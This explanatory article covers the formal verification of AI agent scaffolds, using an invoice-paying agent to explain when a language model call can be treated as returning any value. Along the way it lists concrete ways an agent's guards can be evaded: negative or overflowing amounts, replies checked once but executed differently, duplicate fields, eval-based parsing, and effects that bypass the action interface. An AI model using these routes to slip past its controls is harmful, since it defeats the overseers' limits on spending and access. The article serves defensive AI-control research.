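# When a language model call can be treated as returning any value: soundness conditions for verifying agent software

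## The model call, the program around it, and the "any value" assumption

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program called the *scaffold*. The scaffold sends text to the model, reads the text that comes back, and acts on it, for example by opening a file or sending a payment. A *model call* is one request from the scaffold to the model, lasting from when the request is sent until the scaffold stops waiting for a reply.

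Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every run it can have. It works on programs whose code people can read and reason about, such as a scaffold. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which people cannot usefully read or reason about in this way. A verifier can leave the model out of the proof by assuming that the call may return any value, then proving that the scaffold stays safe whatever comes back. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses this approach to prove limits on the actions of an agent framework. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) starts from the same assumption for "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Such a proof does not require trust in the model, and it still holds if a stronger model replaces the current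 one. Whether it holds for the real system depends on what else a call can do besides return a value.

### One turn of the loop, and an agent that pays invoices

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation for Claude models, describes the usual loop. The scaffold sends a request with the user's task and a list of tools, each with a name and a fixed shape for its arguments. If the model's reply calls for a tool, it contains the tool's name and arguments, but nothing happens outside the conversation until the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends a new request with the earlier messages, the reply and the result. It repeats these steps for as long as the replies call for tools.

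In this example, a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. On each turn the model may return one of three actions: Read(path), Pay(payee, amount) or Finish. Amounts are whole dollars. The company starts the program once each morning, so one run covers one day.

```
spent := 0;  history := [task]
repeat:
    action := CallModel(history)
    if action = Finish: stop
    result := "refused"
    if action = Read(path) and Inside(path, "/invoices"):
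        result := ReadFile(path)
    if action = Pay(payee, amount) and amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 1000:
        spent := spent + amount
        result := SendPayment(payee, amount)
    history := history + [action, result]
```

CallModel sends the request, waits for the reply and converts it into one of the three actions. The guards are the conditions checked before ReadFile and SendPayment. Inside has to resolve a path to its actual location before checking whether it is in the folder, because comparing only the opening characters would accept "/invoices/../payroll/salaries.csv", which leads outside the folder.

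The company wants three things of this program:

- S1: the total paid never exceeds $1,000 a day.
- S2: reads stay inside the folder "/invoices".
- S3: the contents of the customer file, which lies in that folder, never leave the company.

All three concern *effects*, meaning changes or messages outside the scaffold's own variables. Transferring $60 to a supplier is an effect, but adding 60 to `spent` is not. S1 and S2 are also *trace properties*, which can be checked on each run separately. Moon and Varshney write a run, or trace, as a sequence of steps, each recording the system's state, the action the model returned and the event that reached the outside. For example, an auditor can tell from the record of one day with payments of $940 and $100 that S1 failed that day. S3 is not a trace property, because checking whether the contents leaked requires comparing runs in which the file held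 different things.

### What a proof about the scaffold covers

A programmer could test the invoice agent by feeding it replies and watching the total, but each test covers only one sequence of replies. A proof covers every sequence by using conditions instead of particular values. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) sets out the standard notation, a triple {p} f {q}, which means that if condition p holds before the program f runs, and f finishes, then condition q holds afterwards. For example, {spent ≤ 940} spent := spent + 60 {spent ≤ 1000} is true, and one line of arithmetic proves it for every starting value that the condition allows.

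To reason about a loop without knowing how many turns it will take, the prover picks a condition called the loop invariant. The prover shows that the invariant is true when the loop starts, and that if it is true before a turn, it is also true after that turn. It is therefore true after every turn.

The verifier cannot examine the code of some procedures, such as SendPayment, which hands the payment over to a bank. It works instead from a *contract*, the stated assumptions that stand in for the missing code. A contract for SendPayment might state that, given a positive amount, it transfers either that amount, once, or nothing. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes such assumptions as `requires` clauses, which the caller must satisfy, and `ensures` clauses, which the caller may rely on afterwards. If the procedure has no body, the verifier assumes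 the `ensures` clauses without proving them.

The *frame condition* is the part of a contract that states what a call leaves unchanged. For SendPayment, it would include "`spent` keeps its value". Without it, a verifier would have to assume that a payment might reset `spent` to zero, and could not prove S1. In Dafny, a `modifies` clause lists the objects a method may change, and a method without one cannot change any existing object.

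### Why the model does not get the same treatment

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network, like a program, follows a precise sequence of instructions, so formal methods could in principle apply to it. The first practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of texts up to a given length grows exponentially with the length. They add that if a verifier can only query the model, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is proportional to the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about 10^47 texts of exactly ten tokens, and a working agent's history contains thousands of tokens.

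The property to be proved can also be hard to specify formally. "The model asks only for payments that the company owes" can't be written as a formula over the model's output, because its truth depends on contracts, deliveries and people's intentions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) faces the same problem with harmful text, which has no complete formal specification, so it uses an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each complete response instead.

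Wadhwa and colleagues can use it to prove a different but useful kind of statement, which bounds the probability that the checker accepts the model's response to one fixed prompt. Their method explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable. The total probability of the accepted responses gives a lower bound, and adding the probability of the unexplored responses gives an upper bound. If accepted responses make up 90 per cent and unexplored ones 4 per cent, the true figure lies between 90 and 94 per cent. They ran the method on five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. By sampling prompts, they can extend the result to a statistical estimate over a distribution of prompts.

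S1, however, contains the word "never", so a high probability of compliance is not enough. Even if someone established that each reply respects the spending limit with probability 99.9 per cent, the chance of no violation over 1,000 independent calls would be about 37 per cent. A one-line guard does better, which is the reason for moving the proof from the model to the scaffold.

### Any value, and the worst one

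Verification tools represent an unknown value with the command *havoc*, which gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type. In Dafny, it is written `action := *`. Donaldson's lecture on software reliability, *Static Program Verification (ctd.)*, gives the example of a variable x that holds 5. After `havoc x`, a verifier can prove neither that x equals 5 nor that it differs from 5. The command is used only for analysis and is never run. In the invoice agent, after `action := *`, the next action may be Finish, a request to read the payroll, or a trillion-dollar payment to a nonexistent payee.

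Havoc assigns no probabilities to values, and the proof must deal with every value, whereas in a random choice a rare value counts for little. CPROVER's *Nondeterminism*, a manual page for a family of program checkers, makes this distinction explicitly.

Replacing CallModel with havoc is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real component and possibly more. If the real model requests three payments to known suppliers, havoc allows that sequence, along with countless others no model would ever produce. Certora, which makes a verifier for blockchain programs, explains in its *Glossary* that over-approximation is safe because a property that holds for the larger set of behaviours also holds for the smaller set inside it. By contrast, a stub that always returns Finish omits some of the real model's behaviours. Someone who used it could prove S1 at once, but the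 proof would be worthless because the real model also returns Pay.

Over-approximation can cause false alarms. Suppose the company adds a requirement that money goes only to suppliers on its books. The proof fails because havoc may pick any payee and no guard checks the payee. It fails even if the actual model has never got a payee wrong. The verifier cannot rely on model behaviour that nobody has written down, so any property it proves under havoc must follow from the scaffold's own code. The company must therefore either add a guard or give up the claim.

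The value can be treated as an opponent's choice, which computer scientists call "demonic" nondeterminism. Computer Things' *The Angels and Demons of Nondeterminism* (2025) describes this as a system that always makes the worst choice open to it, so one path that violates the property is enough to make a bug. Mamouras gives user input as an example, because a program can't control a person, who may decide to act as an adversary. Metere applies the idea to language models, treating the model as an adversary restrained only by the typed interface. The model need not be malicious, since an arithmetic mistake, an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice and deliberate sabotage all reach the scaffold as a value of `action`.

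Even a small error in the guard can make the proof fail. Suppose the programmer leaves out the test `amount > 0`. The agent has spent $940, and the model returns a payment of minus $500. The sum is 440, so the guard accepts the payment and `spent` falls to 440, but the bank ignores the negative transfer. Next the model returns a payment of $560, which the guard also accepts because it brings `spent` to exactly 1,000. The company has now paid out $1,500. A tester might sample replies for months without seeing a negative amount. Under havoc, the proof must cover negative amounts, so the proof of S1 fails until the programmer puts the test back.

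### Proving S1 by hand

With the guard complete, the proof takes only a few steps. Let `paid` stand for the money that has actually left the company's account today, and assume that SendPayment keeps to its contract. The loop invariant is

paid ≤ spent ≤ 1000.

The invariant holds on entry because `paid` and `spent` are both 0. If it holds at the start of a turn, and we replace the model call with `action := *`, it still holds after the call, whatever value `action` has, because the havoc command changes only `action` and the invariant involves only `paid` and `spent`. The rest of the proof is by cases.

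- If the action is Finish, the program stops and no money moves.
- If it is a Read, neither number changes, whether or not the guard lets the read through.
- If it is a Pay that the guard refuses, neither number changes.
- If it is a Pay that the guard accepts, then amount > 0 and spent + amount ≤ 1000. The new value of `spent` is that sum, so it is at most 1,000. SendPayment transfers at most `amount`, so the new `paid` is at most the old `paid` plus `amount`, which is at most the new `spent`.

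The invariant therefore holds at the end of the turn. The program raises the counter before it sends the money, so `paid` cannot exceed `spent` even in the middle of a turn. If the bank rejects a transfer, the agent spends less than it could have.

If the agent has spent $940 of its $1,000 daily limit and the model asks for $100, the guard computes a total of $1,040 and refuses. If the model asks for $60 instead, the guard allows the payment and then refuses any more that day. The argument doesn't depend on why the model made the request or how cleverly it did so. It does assume ordinary arithmetic, without overflow. In a signed 32-bit variable, adding 2,147,483,647 to 940 wraps round to a negative number, which the guard would accept as below the limit. The code must therefore use integers that do not overflow or check for overflow itself.

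The proof of S2 is even shorter. Whatever path havoc supplies, ReadFile runs only after Inside has accepted that path. The proof assumes that Inside is correct and that the path still leads to the same place when ReadFile opens it.

In the proof of S1, the invariant survived the model call because `action := *` changes only `action`. Modelling the call this way assumes as little as possible about the reply, but it also assumes that nothing else changed while the scaffold waited: the counter kept its value, no money moved and no file opened. Nothing in the scaffold's code establishes this. It is a frame condition on a procedure that nobody has analysed, and the proof uses it without stating it.

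A real call may do more than fill one variable. Anthropic's documentation lists tools, including web search and code execution, that the company's servers run during the call, before the scaffold receives any reply and so before any guard can act. A call may also fail or never return. The question is therefore when a proof that replaces the model call with "any value" still holds for the agent that makes the real call.

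## When "any value" is a sound stand-in: the condition and a theorem that relies on it

A real model call starts in a scaffold state s, which holds `spent`, `history` and the program's other variables, and an outside state w, which covers everything else the call could touch, such as files, the bank account and the provider's servers. It ends with an outcome o, new states s′ and w′, a list E of the effects that happened in between, and an elapsed time t. The same starting point can lead to many endings, so a call is a relation, the set of all combinations

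(s, w) → (o, s′, w′, E, t)

that can occur. The havoc command `action := *` allows only these combinations:

(s, w) → (v, s with `action` = v, w, no effects), for every v of type Action.

Taken literally, havoc does not over-approximate any real call, because real calls take time and always change some external state, even if only the provider's billing records. The proof of S1 can still hold because S1 does not depend on time or billing. The comparison should therefore cover only effects that can change whether the property holds.

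### The condition and its premises

Let obs(r) be the part of a run r that the property mentions. For S1, it is the list of payments the agent made that day. Havoc is a sound stand-in for the call if

for every run r of the real system, there is a run h of the havoc program with obs(h) = obs(r).

A proof under havoc covers every h. If the property depends only on obs(h), it then holds for r as well.

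To find out when such an h exists, we can build it alongside r, keeping the scaffold's variables and the observed effects the same in both. Between calls, both programs run the same code, so they stay in step as long as they read the same things from outside. At a call, the havoc program can do only one thing, which is to choose a value for `action`. That choice keeps the two runs in step, and the result carries over to the real system, under six premises:

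- P1: The declared type covers every outcome. If the real call ends in something that is not an Action, such as a refusal in prose or an error message, the havoc program has no matching value to choose. A call that never returns is harmless for S1, because the payments made so far also occur in some havoc run, but it breaks a claim that the agent finishes each day.
- P2: The call changes no other scaffold variable. If `spent` falls from 940 to 0 while the scaffold waits, the real program accepts the next payment of $100. The havoc program still holds 940 and refuses it.
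- P3: The call itself causes no effect that the property mentions. Whether this holds depends on the property. A web search that the provider runs during the call leaves S1 intact, but it violates a rule that the agent contacts no outside website.
- P4: Neither the property nor the scaffold's code depends on how long the call took or how large the reply was. A rule that no payment leaves after 5 p.m. fails here if the program checks the clock before the call and the reply arrives an hour later.
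- P5: If the model could have changed something outside, the proof lets a later read of it return anything. Suppose the company adds an action Write(path, text) for notes in the invoice folder, and a guard that checks each payee against "/invoices/suppliers.txt". The model can add a payee to the list on one turn and pay it on the next. A proof that treats the list as fixed misses this run.
- P6: The property is a trace property. The condition matches runs one at a time and leaves open how they compare with each other. Havoc allows the same replies whatever the customer file holds, whereas a real model that has read the file can repeat its contents.

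P5 needs no special case for a model that remembers earlier conversations. The model's memory can affect the scaffold only through a later reply, which is already allowed to be any value.

The premises are sufficient, but they may not all be necessary for a particular program. For example, a call that overwrites a variable no guard reads does not make S1 false. The premises are useful because a reviewer can check them one by one, whereas nobody can inspect every real run.

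### The theorem in *Containment Verification*

Moon and Varshney prove a general version of this matching argument. They describe a scaffold as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set A of typed actions, a set of boundary events (effects at the scaffold's edge, such as payments), a starting state and a relation listing the allowed steps. A step

s —a/e→ s′

means that in state s, after the model has returned action a, the scaffold may emit event e and move to state s′. Every state must have at least one step for every action. Without this requirement, a system that simply had no step for negative payments would have no runs containing one, and a proof about all its runs would skip the case.

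The havoc traces of a system are all the runs from the starting state in which each action is an arbitrary member of A. The safety property is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. A refused action counts as a step with a "no effect" event, so Π applies to what the scaffold does rather than to what the model outputs.

The theorem compares two such systems. M is a short description of safe behaviour, and I describes in detail how the scaffold operates. I refines M if there is a relation between their states, and another between their events, that meet three conditions:

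- R1: The two starting states are related.
- R2: Whenever the current states are related and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action, with a related event, to a state related to I's new state.
- R3: If M's step satisfies its safety condition Π_M, then the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

For the invoice agent, M needs only one number, p, the total paid so far, which starts at 0. When the action is a payment of a positive amount, M may do nothing or, if p + amount ≤ 1000, pay it. On every other action it does nothing. Its safety condition is p′ ≤ 1000. I has the program's variables and also records `paid`, and its safety condition is paid′ ≤ 1000. We call a state of M and a state of I related when p = paid and paid ≤ spent ≤ 1000.

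Suppose `spent` is 940 but `paid` is 900, because the bank rejected an earlier transfer of $40, and the model call now returns a request for $60. The guard accepts the request and `spent` becomes 1,000. If the bank accepts the transfer, `paid` becomes 960, and M can match this step because 900 + 60 is below 1,000. If the bank rejects it, M matches the step by doing nothing. R3 holds because p and `paid` are still equal after the step. The relation between the states contains the loop invariant from the hand proof, and checking R2 involves the same case analysis as that proof.

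By Theorem 3.2, if every havoc trace of M satisfies Π_M at every step (A1) and I refines M (A2), then every run of I satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever oracle supplies the actions. An oracle is any function from the history so far to an action. The theorem also covers a model that samples its replies at random, because once the random draws are fixed, the model behaves like such a function.

The proof starts with any oracle and any run of I that it can produce. By R1, the starting states of I and M are related. By R2, M can match the first step of I and end in a related state, so R2 applies again to the next step, and so on. This gives a run of M with the same actions as the run of I. Each of those actions belongs to A, so the run of M is a havoc trace, and by A1 it satisfies Π_M at every step. R3 then implies that Π_I holds at every step of the run of I.

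The proof uses P1 in the phrase "each of those actions belongs to A". Most of the other premises are built into the form of the formal model. A step consists of a state, an action, an event and a next state, and the oracle chooses only the action, so within the theorem it cannot itself change a variable or cause an event. A step does not include elapsed time. Because Π applies to one step at a time, it can express only trace properties, and anything cumulative, such as `paid`, has to be part of the state. Whoever writes I must ensure P5 by letting a read return anything the language model may have written.

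### Effect exclusivity

Theorem 3.2 concerns two mathematical systems. Corollary 3.3 applies it to a running program. If each externally visible effect of the program corresponds to an event in I, then every such effect obeys Π_I. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*. It requires every effect the agent can bring about to pass through the typed action interface and to appear in the model as an event. Dafny does not check this claim about the deployed machine, so someone has to establish it by isolating the process and reviewing what it can reach.

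Effect exclusivity supplies P3 but not P2. Suppose another process resets `spent` to 0 when the agent has paid out $940. Every payment still passes through the guard and corresponds to an event in I, so no effect has bypassed the interface, yet the total can reach $1,940. I has no step in which `spent` drops, so the real run is not a run of I. The corollary therefore also needs the running program to behave as I describes. Moon and Varshney list this requirement separately among their limitations, under "specification fidelity". Their theorem holds for the operational model, not for the running Python, and the model leaves out concurrency, side channels, timing and hardware.

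The paper lists three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof may fail, an effect may bypass the modelled interface, or Π_I may not express what people wanted. Dafny detects only the failed proof.

The strength of the result also depends on how narrow the actions are. The action RunShell(command), for example, can do nearly anything the process is allowed to do. Even if effect exclusivity holds, Π_I will guarantee little unless it can distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that the interface designer determines how much a proof can guarantee.

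### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. A developer defines an agent as a graph of nodes joined by labelled edges. Each node does some work and returns a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. They verified this dispatch loop for an interface with four kinds of action and three limits: the agent reads only files under a set workspace folder, calls only tools on an allowlist, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

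An automated pipeline wrote the specifications and proofs, using two Claude models to read the code, draft the definitions and repair failed proofs. A model that has seen the code may write a specification that only restates what the code does and so forbids nothing. The pipeline therefore withholds the implementation from the step that drafts the safety property and gives it only the interface and a template, a restriction Moon and Varshney call an information barrier.

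Three automatic checks follow. The specification must parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Verification must fail if the pipeline reduces the proof's invariant to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proof's lemmas. Verification must also fail when a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof.

Moon and Varshney tested two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. All paths through the workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny proved every final obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. These results show that the proof is quick to check for a very small framework, but they are little evidence about frameworks with dozens of actions and more complicated dispatch rules, which Moon and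 Varshney name as the next test.

One of the specifications for the document agent passed every check even though one of its rules had no effect. The specification needed to ensure that the agent added only documents from `allowed_docs` to its list `docs_read`. The template had no fields for documents, only `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. With the barrier in place, the pipeline used the tool fields to represent documents, which gave an oddly named but meaningful rule. Without the barrier, the drafting model had information showing that documents were not tools, and it wrote a specification in which `tool_calls` never changes. The rule "every tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because the list of tool calls was always empty, and no rule covered the documents.

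The checks missed this because they test the part of the proof that keeps the state consistent, not whether each safety rule applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list mentioned in a safety rule can become non-empty in some run. A reader can do the same by hand by looking for a reachable run that contains an event the rule applies to.

For the file limit, the published soundness lemma requires `StartsWith` to hold between each recorded path and the workspace root. If that function only compares opening characters, as its name suggests, the lemma does not guarantee S2 unless another part of the system resolves paths first, as Inside does. The proof can be correct and still leave this gap, because the formula it proves may not express the intended limit.

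Dafny compiles the verified code to Python. Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled program with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This result is useful evidence about the compiler, but it cannot confirm effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypasses the interface leaves no event in the record.

Anyone relying on the theorem must still trust the safety policy, the relations that connect the two systems, the Dafny verifier and compiler, effect exclusivity, and the code that turns the model's reply into an action. The theorem does not cover direct Python calls, open access to files or the network, or faults in the operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the process can reach.

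### What the oracle's declaration assumes

In their Dafny code, the model call is a method without a body:

```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
    returns (action: Action)
    requires v.WF(c)
```

The `extern` marker means the code is implemented outside Dafny, here in Python. The `requires` line means the scaffold must pass a well-formed state. Because there is no `ensures` clause, the verifier can assume nothing about `action` except its type, exactly as with havoc.

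Omitting the `modifies` clause also adds an assumption, that no existing object on the heap (the memory that different parts of a program can share) changes during the call. The method also returns only an action and no updated copy of `v`, so the scaffold's state is the same before and after the call. This is P2, which the proof assumes even though the programmer never wrote it down. According to Dafny's reference manual, a `modifies` clause cannot contain a wildcard meaning "anything", so the most cautious alternative is unavailable.

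The declaration also assumes that the call returns. Dafny requires the clause `decreases *` on any method that might run forever and on every method that calls it. `GetActionFromLLM` has no such clause and no body for Dafny to check, so Dafny assumes that it terminates. PocketFlow's step limit bounds the number of turns in a run, but not how long the scaffold may wait during a turn.

Dafny is a sequential language with no constructs of its own for starting or controlling parallel work, so the proof does not consider a second thread that changes `spent` while the first one waits for a reply. Dafny checks that callers respect a contract, but the programmer is responsible for the contract of an external method. Even when that contract lets the model return anything, the proof still assumes that the call leaves the heap unchanged and eventually returns.

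A false frame condition can also make the whole proof worthless. Dafny's *Modeling External State Correctly*, a wiki page last edited in 2023, describes a map from strings to strings implemented outside Dafny. The postcondition of its `Put` method is that the map contains the new entry, but the programmer has forgotten the `modifies` clause. After one call, Dafny can prove both that the map contains the entry and that it is still empty. From that contradiction it can prove `false`, and therefore any other statement.

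The contract for the oracle above places no condition on the result, so it cannot be contradictory in this way. It could become so if the call also wrote to a log and a programmer added the clause `ensures log.count == old(log.count) + 1` without allowing the log to change. Dafny would then conclude that the count equals itself plus one, and it would accept S1 even if someone deleted the spending guard. The remedy on the wiki page is to write a dummy version of the external code in Dafny and verify it against the contract. If that succeeds, the contract is free of contradictions, although the real code may still violate it.

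### A function or a fresh value for each call

A programmer might declare the model call as a Dafny function instead of a method, because functions can appear inside conditions and other expressions. But the result of a Dafny function depends only on its arguments and any memory it declares that it reads. If CallModel depends only on the prompt, then equal prompts must give equal replies. Real calls can violate this requirement, because models usually sample their replies and a provider can change the model between calls.

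The assumption can hide a serious bug. Consider a scaffold that contains these lines:

```
if Allowed(CallModel(history)):
    Execute(CallModel(history))
```

The program checks one reply and then carries out another. If CallModel is a function, Dafny treats the two replies as equal and proves that every executed action has passed the check. In reality, the first reply may be a payment of $60 and the second a payment of $60,000. If CallModel is a method, each call returns a fresh arbitrary value, and the proof correctly fails. Dafny also doesn't allow a method's result to be passed directly to another call. The programmer has to store the reply in a variable first, which makes it natural to check and execute the same variable.

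Retries cause a related problem. Suppose the scaffold resends the same prompt whenever a reply is malformed. Under the function model, the second reply must also be malformed, so the verifier treats the code that handles a valid reply after a malformed one as unreachable. It then accepts anything in that code, including an unguarded payment. Like the stub that always returns Finish, the function model leaves out behaviour of the real component.

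Moon and Varshney's theorem defines an oracle as a function of the run's whole history. Each step makes the history longer, so no input occurs twice within a run, and the oracle can return different answers to the same question. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a small programming language for agents, uses an oracle in a similar role. Its theorem shows that drawing an oracle at random and then running a deterministic interpreter gives the same distribution of results as the language's probabilistic definition. Fixing the random choices in advance is valid in such a proof as long as repeated prompts can still receive different answers.

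The invoice agent adds to `history` on every turn, so modeling the call as a function of `history` would be sound there. It would become unsound as soon as someone added retries or shortened old histories to save money. Using a fresh value for each call adds no work to the proof of S1 and remains sound under both changes.

### The parser between text and action

Models return text, or structured data that the provider has built from text. A parser turns this output into a value of type Action, which is where the proof starts. Koomullil (2026) similarly argues in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that a program can be checked from the point where a model's output becomes structured. Moon and Varshney trust the parser and its connecting code only to supply values of type Action.

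The parser does not have to interpret the reply correctly to meet this requirement. If the model writes "pay $60" and a bug turns it into a payment of $600, S1 still holds, because the proof also covers a payment of $600. The company may lose money to the wrong supplier, but no more than $1,000 a day.

The parser does have to respect the declared type, and it has more to check when the type is narrower. Suppose the programmer declares `amount` as a `nat`, Dafny's type for non-negative integers. Havoc then never produces a negative amount, so the proof of S1 succeeds even without the test `amount > 0`, and someone may remove the test as redundant. If the parser then passes on an amount of −500 from a real reply, the guard accepts it, and the counter drops as it did in the earlier example. The narrower type has moved the check from verified code into the parser, where nobody has proved that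 it takes place. It is safer to declare `amount` as an ordinary integer and test it in the scaffold.

The parser must also return a result for every text it might receive, including an apology or half a sentence. In the invoice agent, it could convert any text it cannot parse to Finish, which ends the day's run early but cannot break S1.

It also must not cause effects of its own. Some scripting languages have an `eval` command that runs text as code. A parser that uses `eval` to read the model's reply lets the model act before any guard has checked an action, which violates P3 and probably P2.

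Finally, the guard and the tool must work from the same parsed value. Suppose a reply gives the field `amount` twice, first as 60 and then as 6,000. If the guard's parser keeps the first value, and the payment tool parses the original text again and keeps the last, the scaffold approves $60 and sends $6,000. The proof cannot represent this difference because it has only one variable, `action`. The scaffold can prevent the problem by passing the tool only the parsed value.

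### Intercepting every tool request

Metere relies on one structural assumption, that the program running an agent's skills can intercept every tool request before it reaches the operating system or another service. Metere (2026) states in the companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, that every existing program that has adopted the common SKILL.md format satisfies this assumption.

Interception establishes P3 for the tools that the scaffold runs. It does not cover a tool that the provider runs during the call, because the request never reaches the scaffold for approval. A program can use both SKILL.md and such a tool, so the format alone does not establish the assumption. Interception also does not address changes to the scaffold's variables. Metere does acknowledge that the model can bypass interception in another way, by revealing sensitive information in a plain message to the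 user without requesting a tool.

Skills are harder to verify than the invoice agent because they can include scripts, and a single permitted request to run a script may cause many effects. Metere therefore combines three methods. A static analysis reads each script without running it and over-approximates the effects it could have. A typed dispatch step rejects any request for a capability (a kind of effect, such as reading files under a given folder) that the skill has not declared. A bounded search then looks for sequences of requests that change the world without a matching log entry.

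In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches web pages from one domain and summarises them. It declares network access to that domain and permission to read a cache folder. The static analysis finds that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator must either declare the write or change the script. A guard that checked only the model's requests would have missed this write.

The theorem that combines the three methods does not quite follow from its definitions. Metere defines "capability containment" to mean that the skill declared every capability in a session's trace, including those in requests that the gate denied. But a model that may return any value can always request an undeclared capability. The dispatch step stops that request from taking effect but does not keep it out of the trace, so containment fails as defined. The theorem could avoid this by covering only sessions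 without undeclared requests, but it would then leave out the sessions in which the model's output is a problem. Defining containment over executed effects would fix the theorem. Moon and Varshney's theorem avoids the problem by treating a refused action as a step with no effect.

The published implementation is also weaker than the theory. By default, it looks for effects in scripts by matching text patterns, which over-approximates a script's effects only if the patterns catch every way of causing them. An operator can substitute a full analysis tool. The default search tries every sequence of requests up to a maximum length. For a skill with three declared capabilities and the 100-request limit in Metere's example, it would have to try 4^100 sequences, or about 10^60. The example instead uses a logic solver, which checks the sequences without listing them.

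The companion paper adds a runtime check of effect exclusivity. It requires a run's observable side effects to match the approved and executed actions in the log one to one. A file change without a log entry would show that something had bypassed the interface. The check covers only effects the runtime can observe and detects them only afterward, so it can stop the session but cannot reverse a payment.

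The companion paper also ties verification to human oversight. It gives every skill one of four verification levels. At the lowest level, a person must approve each irreversible action. Above that level, the runtime doesn't require approval for irreversible actions that the skill has declared. If an operator raises a skill's level because of a proof with a false premise, those actions can run without review by a person who might have noticed the mistake.

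## State that the call can change besides its result

The hand proof of S1 and the Dafny declaration of the oracle both assume that the scaffold's variables keep their values while it waits for the model. Long before language models, designers of verification tools had to decide what a call may change, because ordinary programs constantly call code that a verifier cannot examine, such as system libraries and other people's services. If the designers allow too few changes, the proofs may be false, and if they allow too many, hardly anything can be proved.

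### The frame problem

Frame conditions are the usual answer to the *frame problem*, the problem of specifying and verifying what an operation does not change. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out the need for this in 1969, according to *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017).

Programmers usually write the list of permitted changes by hand, and they sometimes get it wrong. The ETH group built an analysis that infers the changes automatically, and it exposed two kinds of error. Some lists named properties that never change, which only makes proofs harder. A few left out properties that do change, which makes proofs unsound. The numbers were small, and the team disagreed about the results. But this kind of analysis needs the operation's code, and a model call has no readable code to analyse.

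### What the Certora Prover lets an unknown call change

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds its own data and money. Smart contracts call one another, and the code on the other end may be unknown at verification time, for instance because a user supplies the address later. Certora's verifier, the Prover, replaces such a call with a *summary*, its term for a contract. Certora's *The Methods Block* describes three summaries that return an arbitrary value but differ in what else may change:

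- NONDET changes no contract's state, apart from any money sent with the call. It is sound for "view" functions, which only read data.
- HAVOC_ECF lets every contract change arbitrarily except the one under verification. That contract keeps its state, and its balance does not fall except by what the call itself transfers. This summary assumes that the called code is not *re-entrant*, meaning that it does not call back into the caller before it returns.
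- HAVOC_ALL lets every contract change arbitrarily, including the caller, along with every balance.

HAVOC_ALL is always sound, but it discards everything the Prover had established about the contract's state before the call. A real contract's state changes only through its own methods, but the Prover has no more precise way to express this for unknown code. Certora's *Unresolved Call Harness* says that havoc summaries often lead to false alarms. It lets users write a substitute contract that determines how unknown calls behave, and the proof then covers only calls that behave as the substitute allows.

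By default, the Prover applies NONDET to functions declared read-only and HAVOC_ECF to most other calls. It makes an exception for delegate calls, which run another contract's code directly on the caller's storage. For these, it lets the caller's storage change arbitrarily and keeps other contracts' storage fixed. For an ordinary unknown call, the default therefore assumes that nothing re-enters the caller.

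The command `action := *` treats a model call like NONDET, which assumes that the call changes no state, although a model call may well change some. HAVOC_ALL would be too cautious for the invoice agent, because it lets the unknown call empty the company's account, so nobody could prove S1 for any scaffold. HAVOC_ECF comes closest to the premises of the matching argument. It keeps the scaffold's variables fixed (P2), lets no money leave during the call (P3) and allows the rest of the world to change (P5).

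### What other tools assume by default

CBMC, a checker for C programs from the CPROVER family, has a companion tool that can generate a body for a function whose code is missing. According to CPROVER's *Automatically Generating Properties*, the default body only returns an arbitrary value. With the `havoc` option, the generated body also assigns arbitrary values to the parameters and global variables the user selects by name.

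Even this option can miss state, because it does not follow pointers. In a linked list, each record holds a value and the address of the next record. The generated code overwrites the value in the first record but does not change the later records. If a scaffold kept the day's payments in such a list and passed it to the model call, the proof would assume that all payments after the first stay the same. The option also covers only the program's memory, not files.

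Frama-C, another set of tools for C, uses `assigns` clauses to list what a function may change. If a function has neither code nor a contract, Frama-C generates the clause from the function's parameters. A C version of the model call might have this declaration:

```
void call_model(const char *prompt, struct action *reply);
```

The generated clause would let the call write to `reply`, because the caller has passed its address, but not to a global variable `spent`. In *Jessie*, a message to the project's mailing list, Baudin (2010) explains that generating no clause would amount to "assigns everything", which some analyses cannot use. This is because, according to Frama-C's *user manual 33.0 Arsenic*, if the function could write anywhere in memory, nothing would be known afterwards and the analysis would in effect stop at the first call. Users can still select a mode that assumes the function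 can write anywhere.

Frama-C marks the clause it guesses as unproved, and Frama-C's *eva manual 33.0 Arsenic* warns that the inferred contract may not over-approximate the real function, so the user should verify it carefully. The manual also gives an example of a handwritten contract that promises a pointer has a new value but does not list the pointer among the things the function may change. The promise is then false of the old value, and the analysis stops at that call. As with the contradictory Dafny contract, the rest of the program gets no real check.

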